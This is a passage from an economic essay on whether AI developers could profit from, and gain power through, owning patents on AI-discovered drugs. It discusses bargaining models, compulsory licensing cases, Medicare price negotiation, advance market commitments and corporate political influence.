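The split also depends on whether a party can use its outside option while it is still negotiating. Suppose A can earn 30 from its patent without the drug company. If A can keep earning that money during the talks, the two sides divide the remaining 70 equally, and A gets 30 plus 35, or 65. But if A has to abandon the talks to get the 30, it will stay, because staying brings it 50, and the patent income doesn't raise its share. De Meza and Lockwood (1998) found in *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?* that this distinction can change who should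 own an asset. When taking the alternative ends the talks, it is sometimes better if a person whose investment matters a great deal does not own the assets they work with.

A company's finances also affect its bargaining position, because a company running out of cash cannot hold out for better terms. Merges and Lerner (1997), in *The Control of Strategic Alliances*, analysed 200 contracts that biotechnology companies signed with drug companies or each other. They found that the smaller party obtained more control rights when its finances were healthier. A leading AI developer has far more revenue than a typical biotechnology start-up, so it could probably get better terms for the same molecule.

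### Why a short lead makes ownership more valuable

In these calculations, a developer with the only capable model gains nothing from a patent. But leads in AI tend to be short, so even the leading developer may have reason to own drugs.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models available to the public. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a closed model had first matched its score on an index of AI capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

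The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, but Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could fall up to nine months behind. Chinese companies have lost access to some advanced chips, and American developers are making it harder to train other models on the output of their own. Anthropic's closed rivals are closer. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta all score between Anthropic's best model and Kimi on the index that Tom's Hardware cites, and a drug company that disliked Anthropic's terms could try one of them immediately.

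The drug company could also wait. Suppose only A's model can find the drug today, but B's will be able to in three months. If investors want a return of 10% a year, the delay reduces the drug's value from 100 to about 98. With two models to choose from, the drug company would then get about 65 and A about 16, so A cannot expect 50 today. If A and the drug company agree now and split equally what they gain by not waiting, A gets about 26.

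If A instead spends those three months finding the molecule and patents it, A gets 50 even after B catches up, which is 24 more than it would get without the patent. If A's lead were going to last ten years, the drug company would lose much more by waiting. The same calculation then gives A about 40 without a patent, so owning the drug would add only 10.

Ownership therefore adds most when a developer's lead in AI is short, because it turns a lead of months into a right that lasts for years. Even after the trials, that right may have eight to 12 years left, which is roughly 30 to 50 times as long as Kimi's 93-day lag.

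A developer's lead can be too short to use, though. A ten-week round of laboratory tests, like BigHat's, would take up most of a three-month lead. If rivals caught up within a few weeks, the developer might have plenty of designs but no evidence that any of them worked.

Raschka's estimate is also only a rough guide to how far ahead a developer is in drug discovery. The index measures general ability, and a model that writes excellent code may be no better than competing models at choosing molecules. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. A developer that kept such a model for its own drug programmes would have a longer lead than the public figures suggest, and more time to file patents.

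### Failed trials, rival drugs and large collections

The drug worth 100 is certain to succeed, but most real candidates fail in trials. At the usual success rates, a drug that would bring in 100 if it succeeded is worth only 6 or 7 on average at the start of phase 1, and half of it is worth about 3. Both figures are lower after subtracting the cost of trials.

Developer A also loses the benefit of its patent if B patents a different molecule that treats the disease equally well. The drug company then needs only one of the two developers again, so A's share falls back to 16.7, the same as if it had no patent.

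A developer with many patents may be able to prevent this. If A owned both molecules, the drug company would have no alternative and A would get 50, more than the 33.3 that two separate owners would get between them. A company that uses a short lead to patent every good molecule for a target would therefore gain more than one that patents only the best and leaves the rest to its rivals.

Collecting patents has the opposite effect when a treatment needs two drugs at once. If A and B each own one of the drugs, either can block the treatment. They and the drug company get 33.3 each, so the two owners together get 66.7. If A buys B's patent, only two parties have to agree, and A gets 50. Hart and Moore argue that assets that are useless apart should have a single owner because fewer people can then hold up everyone else.

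A developer that owns patents on several drugs for unrelated diseases gets no more for each drug than if it owned only that one. If it gets half of each drug's value, ten drugs worth 100 each would bring it 500, or 50 per drug. It might try to win a dispute over one drug by threatening to withhold the other nine, but carrying out the threat would cost it the income from all ten.

### Does AI favour a single owner?

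So far the developer and the drug company have been separate. AI might make it more efficient for one company to own everything from discovery to sales. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) makes this argument about the economy in general.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are responding to Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. They imagine a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers, where either the headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns one. All three make efforts that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and then divide the proceeds by the Shapley value. The managers cannot do business with each other without the headquarters.

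Two numbers decide which arrangement creates more value. The first, λ (lambda), measures how many times more a manager's extra effort produces when the headquarters directs both cafés together. The second, α (alpha), is the fraction of that effort's value that a manager could obtain alone, with one café and no headquarters. Central ownership is better whenever:

λ > 1 + 3α

The 3 comes from the Shapley value. In one-sixth of the possible orders of arrival, a manager joins the headquarters before the other manager arrives, and central ownership multiplies the reward for effort in those cases by λ. A manager who owns a café loses the multiplier but can earn something without the headquarters, which matters in half of the orders. Central ownership therefore gives managers a stronger incentive if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to the condition above. If a manager could obtain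 a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to make effort more than 1.6 times as productive. Central ownership can also be better below that threshold if the headquarters' own efforts matter enough.

None of this works if the managers cannot pass on what they know. In that case, a headquarters that owns a café gains nothing from coordination because it does not understand the customers, so the managers should own the cafés, as Hayek's argument implies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens this argument by turning know-how into data that a headquarters can store and copy.

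AI also lets a headquarters handle more information. If there are N cafés and it can keep track of only K of them, and the managers are all alike, central ownership is better when:

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

With ten cafés and α still at a fifth, coordination must make effort about 2.5 times as productive if headquarters can keep track of five cafés, but only 1.24 times as productive if it can keep track of all ten.

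In the drug industry, the local knowledge includes which hospitals recruit patients quickly, how to choose a dose and what a regulator will accept. If AI learned these things from one drug company and made them available to others, more companies could run good trials, and each would be easier to replace. A patent holder that could choose among ten equally capable drug companies would get about 91 of the 100.

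Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge can also flow outwards, from headquarters to local managers, who may then be able to run their own businesses. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published response to their work, Goldfarb considers this a serious possibility. In a restaurant chain, headquarters often has skills that are hard to write down, such as marketing and managing suppliers, while local staff follow a manual. AI could give an independent restaurant the same skills as headquarters. Goldfarb adds that one person with AI may be able to do the work of whole departments, and that AI may spread as quickly as personal computers and the internet did. If several models keep competing, he expects the competition to limit how much power their developers can gain.

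Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name other forces that favour spreading ownership:

- Some knowledge may stay out of AI's reach, including physical skill, unusual preferences and rare cases with little data. Rare side effects are an obvious example in medicine.
- Even if AI made every decision, some would have to happen locally because signals take time to travel. They would also still involve events that no contract had foreseen.
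- Laws on competition, privacy and professional licensing may keep companies separate or require human decisions, and people may want a human in charge even where the law does not require one.

They expect these forces to affect a shrinking part of the economy as AI improves, though they think local decisions may work better in turbulent periods. They cite US retailing as early evidence of centralisation, where the four largest companies' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Most of that rise came before modern AI, so it shows more about computers and large chains than about AI developers.

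Their conditions concern which arrangement creates the most value, and do not identify who the single owner would be. Novartis or Eli Lilly could be the headquarters by renting AI and keeping its own trial data. Central ownership would then make the drug company more powerful and leave the developer with a fee. A developer is more likely to become the owner if drug companies' knowledge is easier to copy than its own model. Open-weight models are about three months behind, and much of the industry's best data is still unpublished, so the drug companies' knowledge currently looks harder to copy.

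## How governments and buyers open access to a patented drug

A patent owner gets good terms because it can refuse to license its drug, but governments can overrule a refusal. Large buyers can also push the price down, or pay the owner to accept a lower one. Governments developed most of these tools long before AI could find drugs, and they work the same way whether a person or an AI proposed the molecule.

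### Compulsory licences

A compulsory licence lets another company make or import a patented drug without the owner's consent. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, allows any member government to issue one. Under Article 31, the company seeking the licence must normally try to reach a deal with the owner first. A government can waive this step in an emergency, or when it wants the drug for public, non-commercial use. The drug must go mainly to the home market, the owner must receive "adequate remuneration", and a court or another independent body must be able to review the decision (IPPT, *Article 31*). WTO members confirmed at Doha in 2001 that countries can choose their own grounds for issuing licences (Wong, 2020, *The case for compulsory licensing during COVID-19*).

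Indian law lets anyone with an interest apply for a compulsory licence once a patent is three years old. The applicant must show that the owner does not meet the public's reasonable needs, charges an unaffordable price, or does not "work" the invention in India, for example by making it there. The Bombay High Court's *Bayer Corporation vs. Union of India* (2014) describes how the Indian drug maker Natco used this law to get a licence for sorafenib, Bayer's drug for kidney and liver cancer.

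Natco asked Bayer for a voluntary licence to make sorafenib in December 2010 and offered to sell it for less than 10,000 rupees a month. Bayer, which charged 280,428 rupees a month, refused within three weeks. Natco applied to India's patent controller for a compulsory licence in July 2011, and the controller granted it in March 2012. The licence let Natco sell the drug for 8,800 rupees a month until the patent expired and required it to pay Bayer 6% of its sales. A tribunal raised the royalty to 7% a year later, and a court upheld the licence in July 2014.

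At a royalty of 7%, Bayer received 616 rupees for each month of treatment Natco sold. Bayer would have needed royalties from about 455 Natco patients to match its revenue from one patient paying Bayer's own price.

Some Indian patients could already buy a cheaper copy, though. According to a case summary by the United Nations trade body UNCTAD (2020), the drug maker Cipla had been selling one since 2008 for about $525 a month, while Bayer was suing Cipla for infringement.

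Brazil used a licence to supply its free HIV treatment programme. *AIDS DRUGS*, from the medical charity MSF, reports that nearly 65,000 of the programme's 170,000 patients took efavirenz, for which Merck charged $580 per patient a year. Merck offered to cut the price to $400. Brazil wanted 65 cents a pill, or about $237 a year, according to KFF Health News' *Brazil To Produce Generic Version of Merck's Antiretroviral Efavirenz*. In May 2007 President Lula signed a licence, and Brazil imported copies from India for about $165 a year per patient while it prepared to make its own. Brazil set Merck's royalty at 1.5%, or roughly $2.50 per patient a year.

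The table compares these licences with others from the same period. The dollar prices for sorafenib come from Mallesons' *Controversial licence granted over patented cancer drug* (2012), and those for Thailand and for Abbott's HIV drug lopinavir/ritonavir come from Wong.

| Country and drug | Owner's price or offer | Price afterwards | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, sorafenib | $5,600 a month | $180 a month | 97% |
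| Brazil, efavirenz | $580 a year | $165 a year | 72% |
| Thailand, efavirenz | $500 a year | $224 a year | 55% |
| Thailand, lopinavir/ritonavir | $2,200 a year | $676 a year | 69% |
| Brazil, lopinavir/ritonavir (threat only) | $3,241 a year | $1,380 a year | 57% |

Abbott cut the price of its drug in Brazil because the country might issue a licence for it. Brazil never issued one, and even after the cut it paid twice as much as Thailand paid for Indian copies.

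Only about twenty countries had issued a licence or publicly considered one by 2020, mostly for HIV drugs. Wong attributes this partly to fear of trade retaliation and partly to the complexity of the process. The rule about the home market is another obstacle for countries that have no drug factories and must import, because it lets exporters send abroad only part of what they make. WTO members agreed on an exception in 2003, but it is cumbersome, and its only well-known use is Canada's export of an HIV drug to Rwanda.

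### Government use and march-in rights in the United States

The US government can use any patented invention, or hire a contractor to make it, without asking the owner. The owner cannot stop this, but can sue the government for reasonable compensation. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, officials raised the possibility of buying copies of Bayer's antibiotic ciprofloxacin, and Bayer cut its price from $1.77 a tablet to 95 cents.

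This power covers only what the government buys or uses, so it does not lower the price for private insurers. The government also can't know in advance how much it will save, because a court sets the compensation afterwards. If the court awarded the owner most of its lost profit, the government would save very little.

March-in rights are narrower, but they could also help private buyers. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a university or company can keep the patent on an invention it made with federal research money, but the agency that funded the work can require it to license others. If the owner refuses, the agency can issue the licence itself, on terms that are reasonable in the circumstances. The agency must first establish that the owner or its licensee has failed to bring the invention into practical use, meet a health or safety need, satisfy federal rules on public use, or follow US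 manufacturing requirements.

No agency has ever used its march-in rights. *Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, counts about a dozen requests to use them, most over the price of drugs or other medical technologies, and agencies refused every one.

Several of the requests concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug with three patents from federally funded research at the University of California. The drug could cost an uninsured American $178,000 a year, and one person the GAO interviewed put the price in other rich countries at $30,000 to $57,000. The Department of Health and Human Services refused the last request in March 2023. It said patients could already get the drug, and the patents would have little time left by the end of the proceedings.

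The department's first reason depends on a disputed phrase in the Act, which says an invention's benefits must be available to the public "on reasonable terms". The Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* explains that campaigners think an excessive price is an unreasonable term, while others think it is enough that people can buy the product. No court has settled the dispute, because no agency has issued a march-in decision that anyone could appeal.

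In December 2023 the government proposed guidance that would have let agencies consider price. About 91% of the 51,762 comments supported it, but all 52 from universities opposed it. Many universities feared that companies would stop licensing their inventions if an agency could later bring in a competitor. Officials also disagreed among themselves, and as of December 2025 they had no date for finishing the guidance.

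Even if the guidance were in force, it would affect few drugs, because most have patents that did not come from federal funding. The government cannot use march-in rights on a drug that a developer found with its own money, however high the price. It could use them on a university's patent if a university scientist found the drug with the same developer's model under a federal grant.

### Medicare's negotiated prices

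Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, accounts for about 32% of US retail drug spending. A 2003 law barred the government from negotiating the prices of drugs that Medicare patients get from pharmacies. Congress changed that in 2022, and Hickey (2023) describes the new rules in *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Under the Inflation Reduction Act*.

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, picks drugs for price negotiation from those it spends the most on. A small-molecule drug must have been approved for at least seven years and a biological drug for at least 11, and neither can have a competing copy on the market. CMS makes an offer, the company makes a counteroffer, and they hold up to three meetings before CMS sends a final offer. The new price takes effect about two years after selection. The law also caps the price. For most drugs, the cap is at most 75% of a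 benchmark wholesale price, falling to 40% once a drug has been approved for 16 years.

A company that refuses to take part faces a tax on the drug's sales that starts at 65% of the combined price and tax and rises to 95%, at which point the tax is 19 times the price. The company can avoid the tax only by withdrawing all its drugs from Medicare and from Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes.

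The first ten negotiated prices took effect in January 2026, and 15 more will follow in January 2027. At the end of November 2026, CMS announced prices for another 13 drugs, to start in 2028. CMS's *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program* lists cuts of 34% to 84% from what Medicare paid in 2025 before rebates. A month of Eli Lilly's diabetes drug Trulicity will fall from $965 to $150, and a month of Gilead's HIV drug Biktarvy from $4,141 to $2,600. *Medicare Announces Price Cuts for 13 Costly Drugs* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Gilead expects to lose about $1.5 billion in Biktarvy sales.

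CMS estimates that the 13 prices would have saved $9.2 billion in 2025, or 45% of its net spending on those drugs. The saving falls to $5.5 billion, or 33%, after counting discounts that manufacturers already pay under a separate scheme.

Companies can still keep some drugs out of Medicare's price negotiations. Stieber (2026) reports in *Medicare announces lower prices for 13 drugs* that AbbVie persuaded a judge to treat Botox as a plasma-derived product, which the law exempts. The law also exempts some drugs for rare diseases, and Congress widened that exemption in 2025. KFF's *People with Medicare Will Face Higher Costs for Some Orphan Drugs* estimates that Medicare and its patients spent $17.5 billion in 2023 on the drugs that gained a delay or an exemption. Rentosertib could qualify if US regulators approved it only for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a rare disease.

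Negotiation also comes late in a drug's life. A small-molecule drug cannot have a negotiated price until about nine years after approval. If its patent protection lasts eight to 12 years after approval, the owner would sell at the lower price for at most three years before copies arrive. For a biological drug, the wait is about 13 years, and its original patent would probably have expired by then.

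### Patent pools and prizes

The Medicines Patent Pool, which the global health agency Unitaid set up in 2010, asks patent owners for voluntary licences and passes them on to generic manufacturers. One agreement can cover many manufacturers and dozens of countries. The owner usually gets a small royalty, or none in the poorest countries, and keeps its richer markets. A pool is particularly useful when a treatment combines drugs from several owners.

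The Medicines Patent Pool's best-known success is dolutegravir, an HIV drug that ViiV Healthcare licensed to it in 2014. By 2023 a year's supply of a combination pill containing dolutegravir cost less than $45. But the patent owner decides which countries a licence covers. Pfizer's licence for its COVID-19 pill, Paxlovid, covered 95 countries with about 53% of the world's people and left out Brazil.

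A prize would go further by replacing the patent. The government would pay whoever developed the drug, then let any qualified manufacturer sell it at close to cost. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in 2011 would have put 0.55% of US GDP each year into a fund and divided the money among new drugs according to how much they improved health.

No country has replaced drug patents with prizes, so nobody knows how well governments would set the size of the prizes. In 1998 the economist Michael Kremer suggested auctioning each patent to find out what companies thought it was worth. The government would usually buy the patent for more than the winning bid and let everyone use the invention. Occasionally it would let the winning bidder buy the patent instead, so that companies had a reason to bid honestly.

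A generous prize could make a developer as rich as a patent would, but the developer would have no say over who made the drug or what it cost.

### Promising to buy

Companies may hesitate to build a factory for a vaccine that poor countries need, because once they have spent the money, buyers can insist on a price that barely covers the cost of each dose. This is the hold-up problem again, with the buyers now in the stronger position. An advance market commitment is meant to solve it by fixing the terms before companies invest.

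In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to a fund for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts to supply the vaccines through Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. They could charge no more than $3.50 a dose, but each also got a share of the fund in proportion to the supply it promised. In an example from Gavi's *How it works*, a company that promises 50 million of the 200 million doses needed each year is entitled to a quarter of the fund, or $375 million.

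Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) report in *Advance Market Commitments* that the pneumococcal vaccines bought under the scheme reached more than 150 million children and saved about 700,000 lives. All three helped design the scheme, and they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it. Their best evidence is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Use of the pneumococcal vaccine in Gavi countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than use of the rotavirus vaccine did. This result is encouraging, but it comes from comparing only two vaccines.

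MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) argues that the scheme did not speed up research, since one pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and others were already in development. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the money. They built enough capacity to meet their contracts but not enough to meet demand. According to MSF, an estimated 26 million children were born without access to the vaccine because of the resulting shortages.

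Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the companies would probably have accepted less than $3.50. But they calculate that offering $2 would have been worse if it carried even a 4% risk of the companies refusing, because the vaccine was worth so much more than it cost. Over a decade, the two original suppliers lowered the price to $2.90, and it reached $2 once the Serum Institute of India joined the scheme.

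A commitment to buy a drug that does not exist yet might suit AI drug discovery well. Anyone with a good model could try to find the molecule, and donors would pay only for one that passed its trials. But donors would have to promise enough to cover the cost of those trials. Kremer and colleagues also note that politicians have little reason to work on a project that may bring benefits only after they leave office.

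### Flat fees for unlimited treatment

A pill costs little to make once a company has developed it, but a buyer that pays for each course of treatment has a reason to ration it. Louisiana treated fewer than 3% of the people with hepatitis C in its Medicaid programme in 2017 because of the cost, according to *Louisiana Medicaid access for treatment and care for hepatitis C virus*. Under a subscription, the buyer pays a fixed sum however many people it treats, so it has a reason to treat as many as it can.

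Australia agreed in 2015 to pay several drug makers a total of about $766 million for an unlimited supply of hepatitis C drugs over five years. Becker's Hospital Review's *Netflix model for pricing hep C drugs expected to lower patient costs* says the government expected to treat about 61,500 people, at $12,460 each. More than 47,000 people received treatment in roughly the first two years. Researchers then projected a total of 104,223 patients, which would lower the cost to $7,352 each, compared with about $55,000 under Australia's usual pricing. If only 71,372 people received treatment, the cost would be $10,736 each, according to slides from the Graduate Institute (2019).

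A later study, *Assessment of the cost-effectiveness of Australia's risk-sharing agreement for direct-acting antiviral treatments* (Scott, Palmer and colleagues, 2021), puts the government's commitment at A$1.2 billion. This is a fifth more than the sum used in the projection, so the cost per patient would also have been a fifth higher, though the agreement would still have been a bargain.

Louisiana and Washington State started similar schemes in 2019. Louisiana pays for the drugs until it reaches a spending cap, and then each extra course costs it almost nothing. Treatment rose among Medicaid patients in both states, according to *Advancing Hepatitis C Elimination through Opt-Out Universal Screening and Treatment*.

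These buyers had an advantage because Gilead and AbbVie both sold a cure, so either company could lose the contract to the other. A subscription does not create that competition by itself. The owner of the only cure for a disease could ask for a flat fee close to the most the government would spend. More patients would get the drug, but the owner would not earn any less.

### Releasing discoveries and tools

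A developer can also give its work away. In 2021, Google DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and it soon let companies use the model commercially. By 2022, it had released more than 200 million predicted structures in a free database. But it kept commercial use of AlphaFold 3 for Isomorphic, whose newer engine is entirely private.

AlphaFold 2 helped every drug company, including Isomorphic's rivals, but a company that used it to design a molecule could still patent the molecule. Open tools mainly weaken a developer's position before a discovery. In the earlier example of a drug worth 100, adding a third capable model cut each developer's share from 16.7 to 8.3. Isomorphic keeps its new engine private, which protects both that share and any drugs the engine finds.

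Publishing the molecules themselves has a more direct effect, because it can stop anyone from patenting them. During the pandemic, scientists in a project called COVID Moonshot posted their work on an antiviral drug online as they went. Volunteers submitted more than 18,000 designs, and the scientists made and tested over 2,400 compounds without seeking patents. They then needed charitable funding to prepare a candidate for human trials, because they could not offer investors exclusive rights.

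### Who would pay to test an unpatented molecule?

AI could make molecules so cheap that universities and charities give away thousands of them. Trials would still cost about $2 billion for each successful drug, and a company that paid for those trials would need some way to stop competitors from copying the drug as soon as it was approved.

The FDA already limits the copying of new drugs through data exclusivity, which lasts five years for a small-molecule drug and 12 for a biological one. Unlike a patent's term, this period does not run during clinical trials.

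A rough calculation suggests that five years is too short at present. Suppose a company spends the $2 billion an average of five years before approval, and its investors want 10% a year. It then needs profits worth $3.2 billion at the time of approval. If the drug sells $2 billion a year and the company keeps 30% as profit, five years of profits are worth only $2.3 billion. Twelve years are worth $4.1 billion, and the company breaks even after about eight. Most drugs sell much less, so they would need longer.

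The result changes if AI improves the choice of targets enough to double the success rates in phases 2 and 3. The cost of trials would fall to about $700 million per success, and five years of exclusivity would then cover the costs of a drug that sold only $1 billion a year. So exclusivity could replace many patents if AI made trials more likely to succeed, but not if it only made molecules cheaper to find.

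Relying on exclusivity would also move power away from AI developers, because the protection goes to the company that runs the trials, regardless of who designed the molecule. A developer that wanted a share would have to pay for trials or keep the molecule secret until it had a contract. This shift may happen anyway if courts decide that nobody can patent a molecule that no human conceived.

Governments and charities could pay for the trials instead. The non-profit Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative did this with fexinidazole, an old compound that a German company had abandoned. It organised trials of the drug against sleeping sickness in central Africa, where the disease is most common, and the French drug maker Sanofi manufactured the pills. European regulators endorsed the drug in 2018. In Britain, the publicly funded RECOVERY trial found in June 2020 that dexamethasone, a cheap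 steroid whose patent had expired decades earlier, cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third.

RECOVERY was quick because doctors already knew how to use the steroid safely and could see within 28 days who had survived. A new molecule for a slowly progressing disease would need all three phases of trials, and most attempts would fail. Those trials would be expensive, but governments already spend comparable sums on finished drugs. The 13 drugs in Medicare's latest round cost it $25.6 billion in 2025 before rebates, enough to pay for the trials behind about a dozen new drugs.

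Governments that fund drug research may find it harder to choose and manage projects than to find the money. An official choosing which molecules to test usually knows less about them than the scientists asking for funds, and may struggle to stop a failing project that has political support. Kremer and colleagues think promises to buy drugs can reduce this problem, because companies then decide what to test and lose their own money when they are wrong. They would combine such promises with direct research funding.

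### An owner of hundreds of drugs

Governments have mostly used these tools on one drug at a time, against companies that own a modest number of drugs. No AI developer is close to owning hundreds, but the slower tools might become impractical against a company that did. Natco's licence took 15 months to obtain and more than two years to defend, and repeating that process for 200 drugs would overwhelm most patent offices.

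Medicare negotiation exempts any drug that costs Medicare less than about $200 million a year. A company with 100 drugs that each cost Medicare $150 million a year would collect $15 billion a year without having to negotiate any of their prices.

A large owner could also retaliate. After Thailand issued its licences, Abbott withdrew applications to register several new drugs there, including a version of lopinavir/ritonavir that did not need refrigeration. Pharmaceutical Business Review reported that the US government put Thailand on its priority watch list for intellectual property. Thailand kept its licences, and Wong credits public support in Thailand and abroad with softening the response.

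A drug's owner loses much less money by withholding it from a small market than from a big one. A company that makes $50 billion a year worldwide and $100 million in one small country could delay every launch there for a year with little effect on its total revenue. If the delay discouraged larger countries from issuing licences of their own, the company would gain far more than it lost.

The same company would find it much harder to threaten the United States. To avoid Medicare's tax, it would have to give up Medicare and Medicaid sales of all its drugs, so the more drugs it owned, the more it would lose. But patients would lose more too, and if many of the drugs had no substitute, the government might concede first.

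Smaller countries have some ways to respond when a patent owner withholds a drug. Withholding it can itself justify a licence, as in India, where the law counts both unmet need and failure to work a patent as grounds. Ghana and Zimbabwe issued licences for all HIV drugs at once. Countries can also buy together, as they do through Gavi, so that an owner can't punish one of them without losing sales in the rest.

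Know-how is harder to obtain by force than patent rights, because a patent licence does not oblige the owner to explain how it makes the drug. Indian chemists could copy sorafenib and efavirenz because both are small molecules, but making an antibody or a vaccine may depend on cell lines and methods that the original manufacturer has never published. Moderna promised in 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic, but the South African company Afrigen, working from published information without Moderna's help, did not produce its first laboratory batches of a copy until early 2022. It still had to test the vaccine and learn to make it in bulk.

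AI might shorten that work, since a model that can plan experiments can also help a competitor reconstruct a manufacturing process. Until it does, governments are better off asking for know-how before they commit their money. MSF criticised the pneumococcal scheme for not requiring manufacturers to share their technology with producers in developing countries. The donors could have made that a condition before committing their $1.5 billion.

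## Whether owning cures brings political power

Compulsory licences, negotiated prices and march-in rights work only if a government is willing to use them. A company with enough influence over that government might never face them.

Owning cures could bring political influence in two stages. The owner first gets a large income, or control over something people badly need, and then uses that income or control to get its way with governments. This would make an AI developer more powerful only if it added to the influence the developer already has from controlling the AI.

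### Could drug profits make a government dependent?

Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, describes how AI companies could become rich enough to get governments to do what they want. Governments have selfish reasons to look after their citizens, because healthy, contented people do more work, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. One way companies could gain power is if AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, which would weaken those reasons. Elections might continue, but Hadshar fears that governments would mostly serve the companies.

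Hadshar illustrates the danger with an invented company, Apex AI. By 2032, AI companies generate most US federal tax revenue, and Apex supplies the security systems and AI advisers that the government's AI council uses. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with another AI company, the council's economic models predict a collapse and the proposal fails. Apex's power over the government comes from AI workers and AI advice, and doesn't depend on owning patents.

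Drugs alone could hardly produce that kind of dependence. The five successful drugs in the earlier calculation would earn their owner $3 billion a year. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, the owner would pay $630 million, or about one dollar in every 8,000 that the federal government collects.

A company can sway small countries more easily because it can choose where to hold its patents, and so where it books much of its profit. A few American technology and drug companies pay much of Ireland's corporation tax. When the European Commission ordered Ireland in 2016 to collect €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, the Irish government challenged the order in court and lost in 2024. A drug owner might win similar favours from the country where it books its profits, but that country seldom decides what most of the drug's patients pay.

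Hadshar's argument about tax also implies that a government that no longer needs healthy workers has less financial reason to buy medicines, so owning medicines would give a company less leverage over it. But voters and officials would still want to live, so a cure for a disease they feared would keep much of its value.

A company could also outgrow the rest of the world, though none is close today. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in about $680 billion a year, equal to 0.6% of world output. Hadshar imagines a developer whose AI speeds up its own improvement until nobody else can compete. About half of world output, some $50 trillion a year, now pays for human labour, and a similar share might pay for AI labour instead. If the developer kept its monopoly and grew faster than everyone else for long enough, it would end up with nearly all the world's resources.

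Hadshar calls this speculative and lists what it would require. The company or country would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade, and stop its technology from spreading. Its people would also have to stay united, even though one faction could later try to outgrow the others in the same way.

Drug sales are tiny compared with the world economy. A company would need 69 drugs that each sold as well as Eli Lilly's tirzepatide to bring in the equivalent of 1% of world output, and more than 3,000 to match what the world spends on labour.

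In Hadshar's account, a developer with a monopoly on the best AI could also design powerful new technologies. It might grow faster by secretly using a better chip or a cheaper source of energy. It could not use a cure this way, because a cure earns nothing until other people take it.

Lobbying takes much less money than outgrowing the world economy. Social Europe's *Intellectual monopoly capitalism* cites a finding that technology companies were already by far the biggest business lobby in the European Union's institutions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI could create personal fortunes in the trillions and give their owners outsize political influence (Angelo 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). Those fortunes would come mainly from shares in AI companies. Drug profits could pay for more lobbyists, but lack of money probably isn't what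 limits developers' influence now.

### Power over knowledge that a company doesn't own

The economist Cecilia Rikap thinks legal title is too narrow a measure of corporate power. In *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021), she argues that the most powerful corporations are "intellectual monopolies", which draw income and power from controlling knowledge and data. These monopolies, many of them digital or pharmaceutical companies, concentrate wealth in the United States and China, while developing countries fall further behind.

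An intellectual monopoly is a company that turns knowledge much of society helped to create into its own intangible assets. It can then direct what other organisations do, including ones it does not own. Rikap's *From global value chains to corporate production and innovation systems* uses "corporate production and innovation system" to mean everything such a company can plan in this way, from supply chains to online platforms. SOMO's *The power to profit without producing* applies the idea to drug and technology companies, and describes controlling the infrastructure of innovation as their central strategy.

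The drug industry already looks something like this. In *Intellectual monopolies as a new pattern of innovation and technological regime*, Rikap (2023) uses evidence from pharmaceuticals and information technology to explain how large, long-lived companies coexist with many small ones that come and go. Deals like Takeda's purchase of zasocitinib from Nimbus sustain this arrangement, because the small company takes the early risk and the large one decides how to develop the drug.

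An AI developer could reach a similar position without owning any drugs. If most laboratories planned their experiments with one company's model, that company would influence which targets they tried and which methods they used, even if its contracts gave customers ownership of every molecule. Controlling the model can also hold back competitors. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’* reports that scientists working on open alternatives to Isomorphic's private drug-design model have had to guess how to match it.

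If Rikap is right, counting an AI developer's patents understates its power. But AI developers still have little control over drug research, because drug makers can keep their data private and switch between rival models. Influence over laboratories also falls short of influence over a government. The best evidence on political influence comes from a company that had something governments urgently wanted.

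### What governments conceded for a vaccine

During the COVID-19 pandemic, most governments agreed to pay compensation if a vaccine injured someone. This is fairly normal in a pandemic, since some side effects are too rare to appear in trials. But in early 2021, officials from Argentina and another Latin American country told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that Pfizer wanted much broader protection. According to the Bureau's report, carried by the Buenos Aires Times as *'Held to ransom'* (2021), Pfizer asked governments to cover claims arising from its own negligence, fraud or malice, which could include shipping the wrong vaccine.

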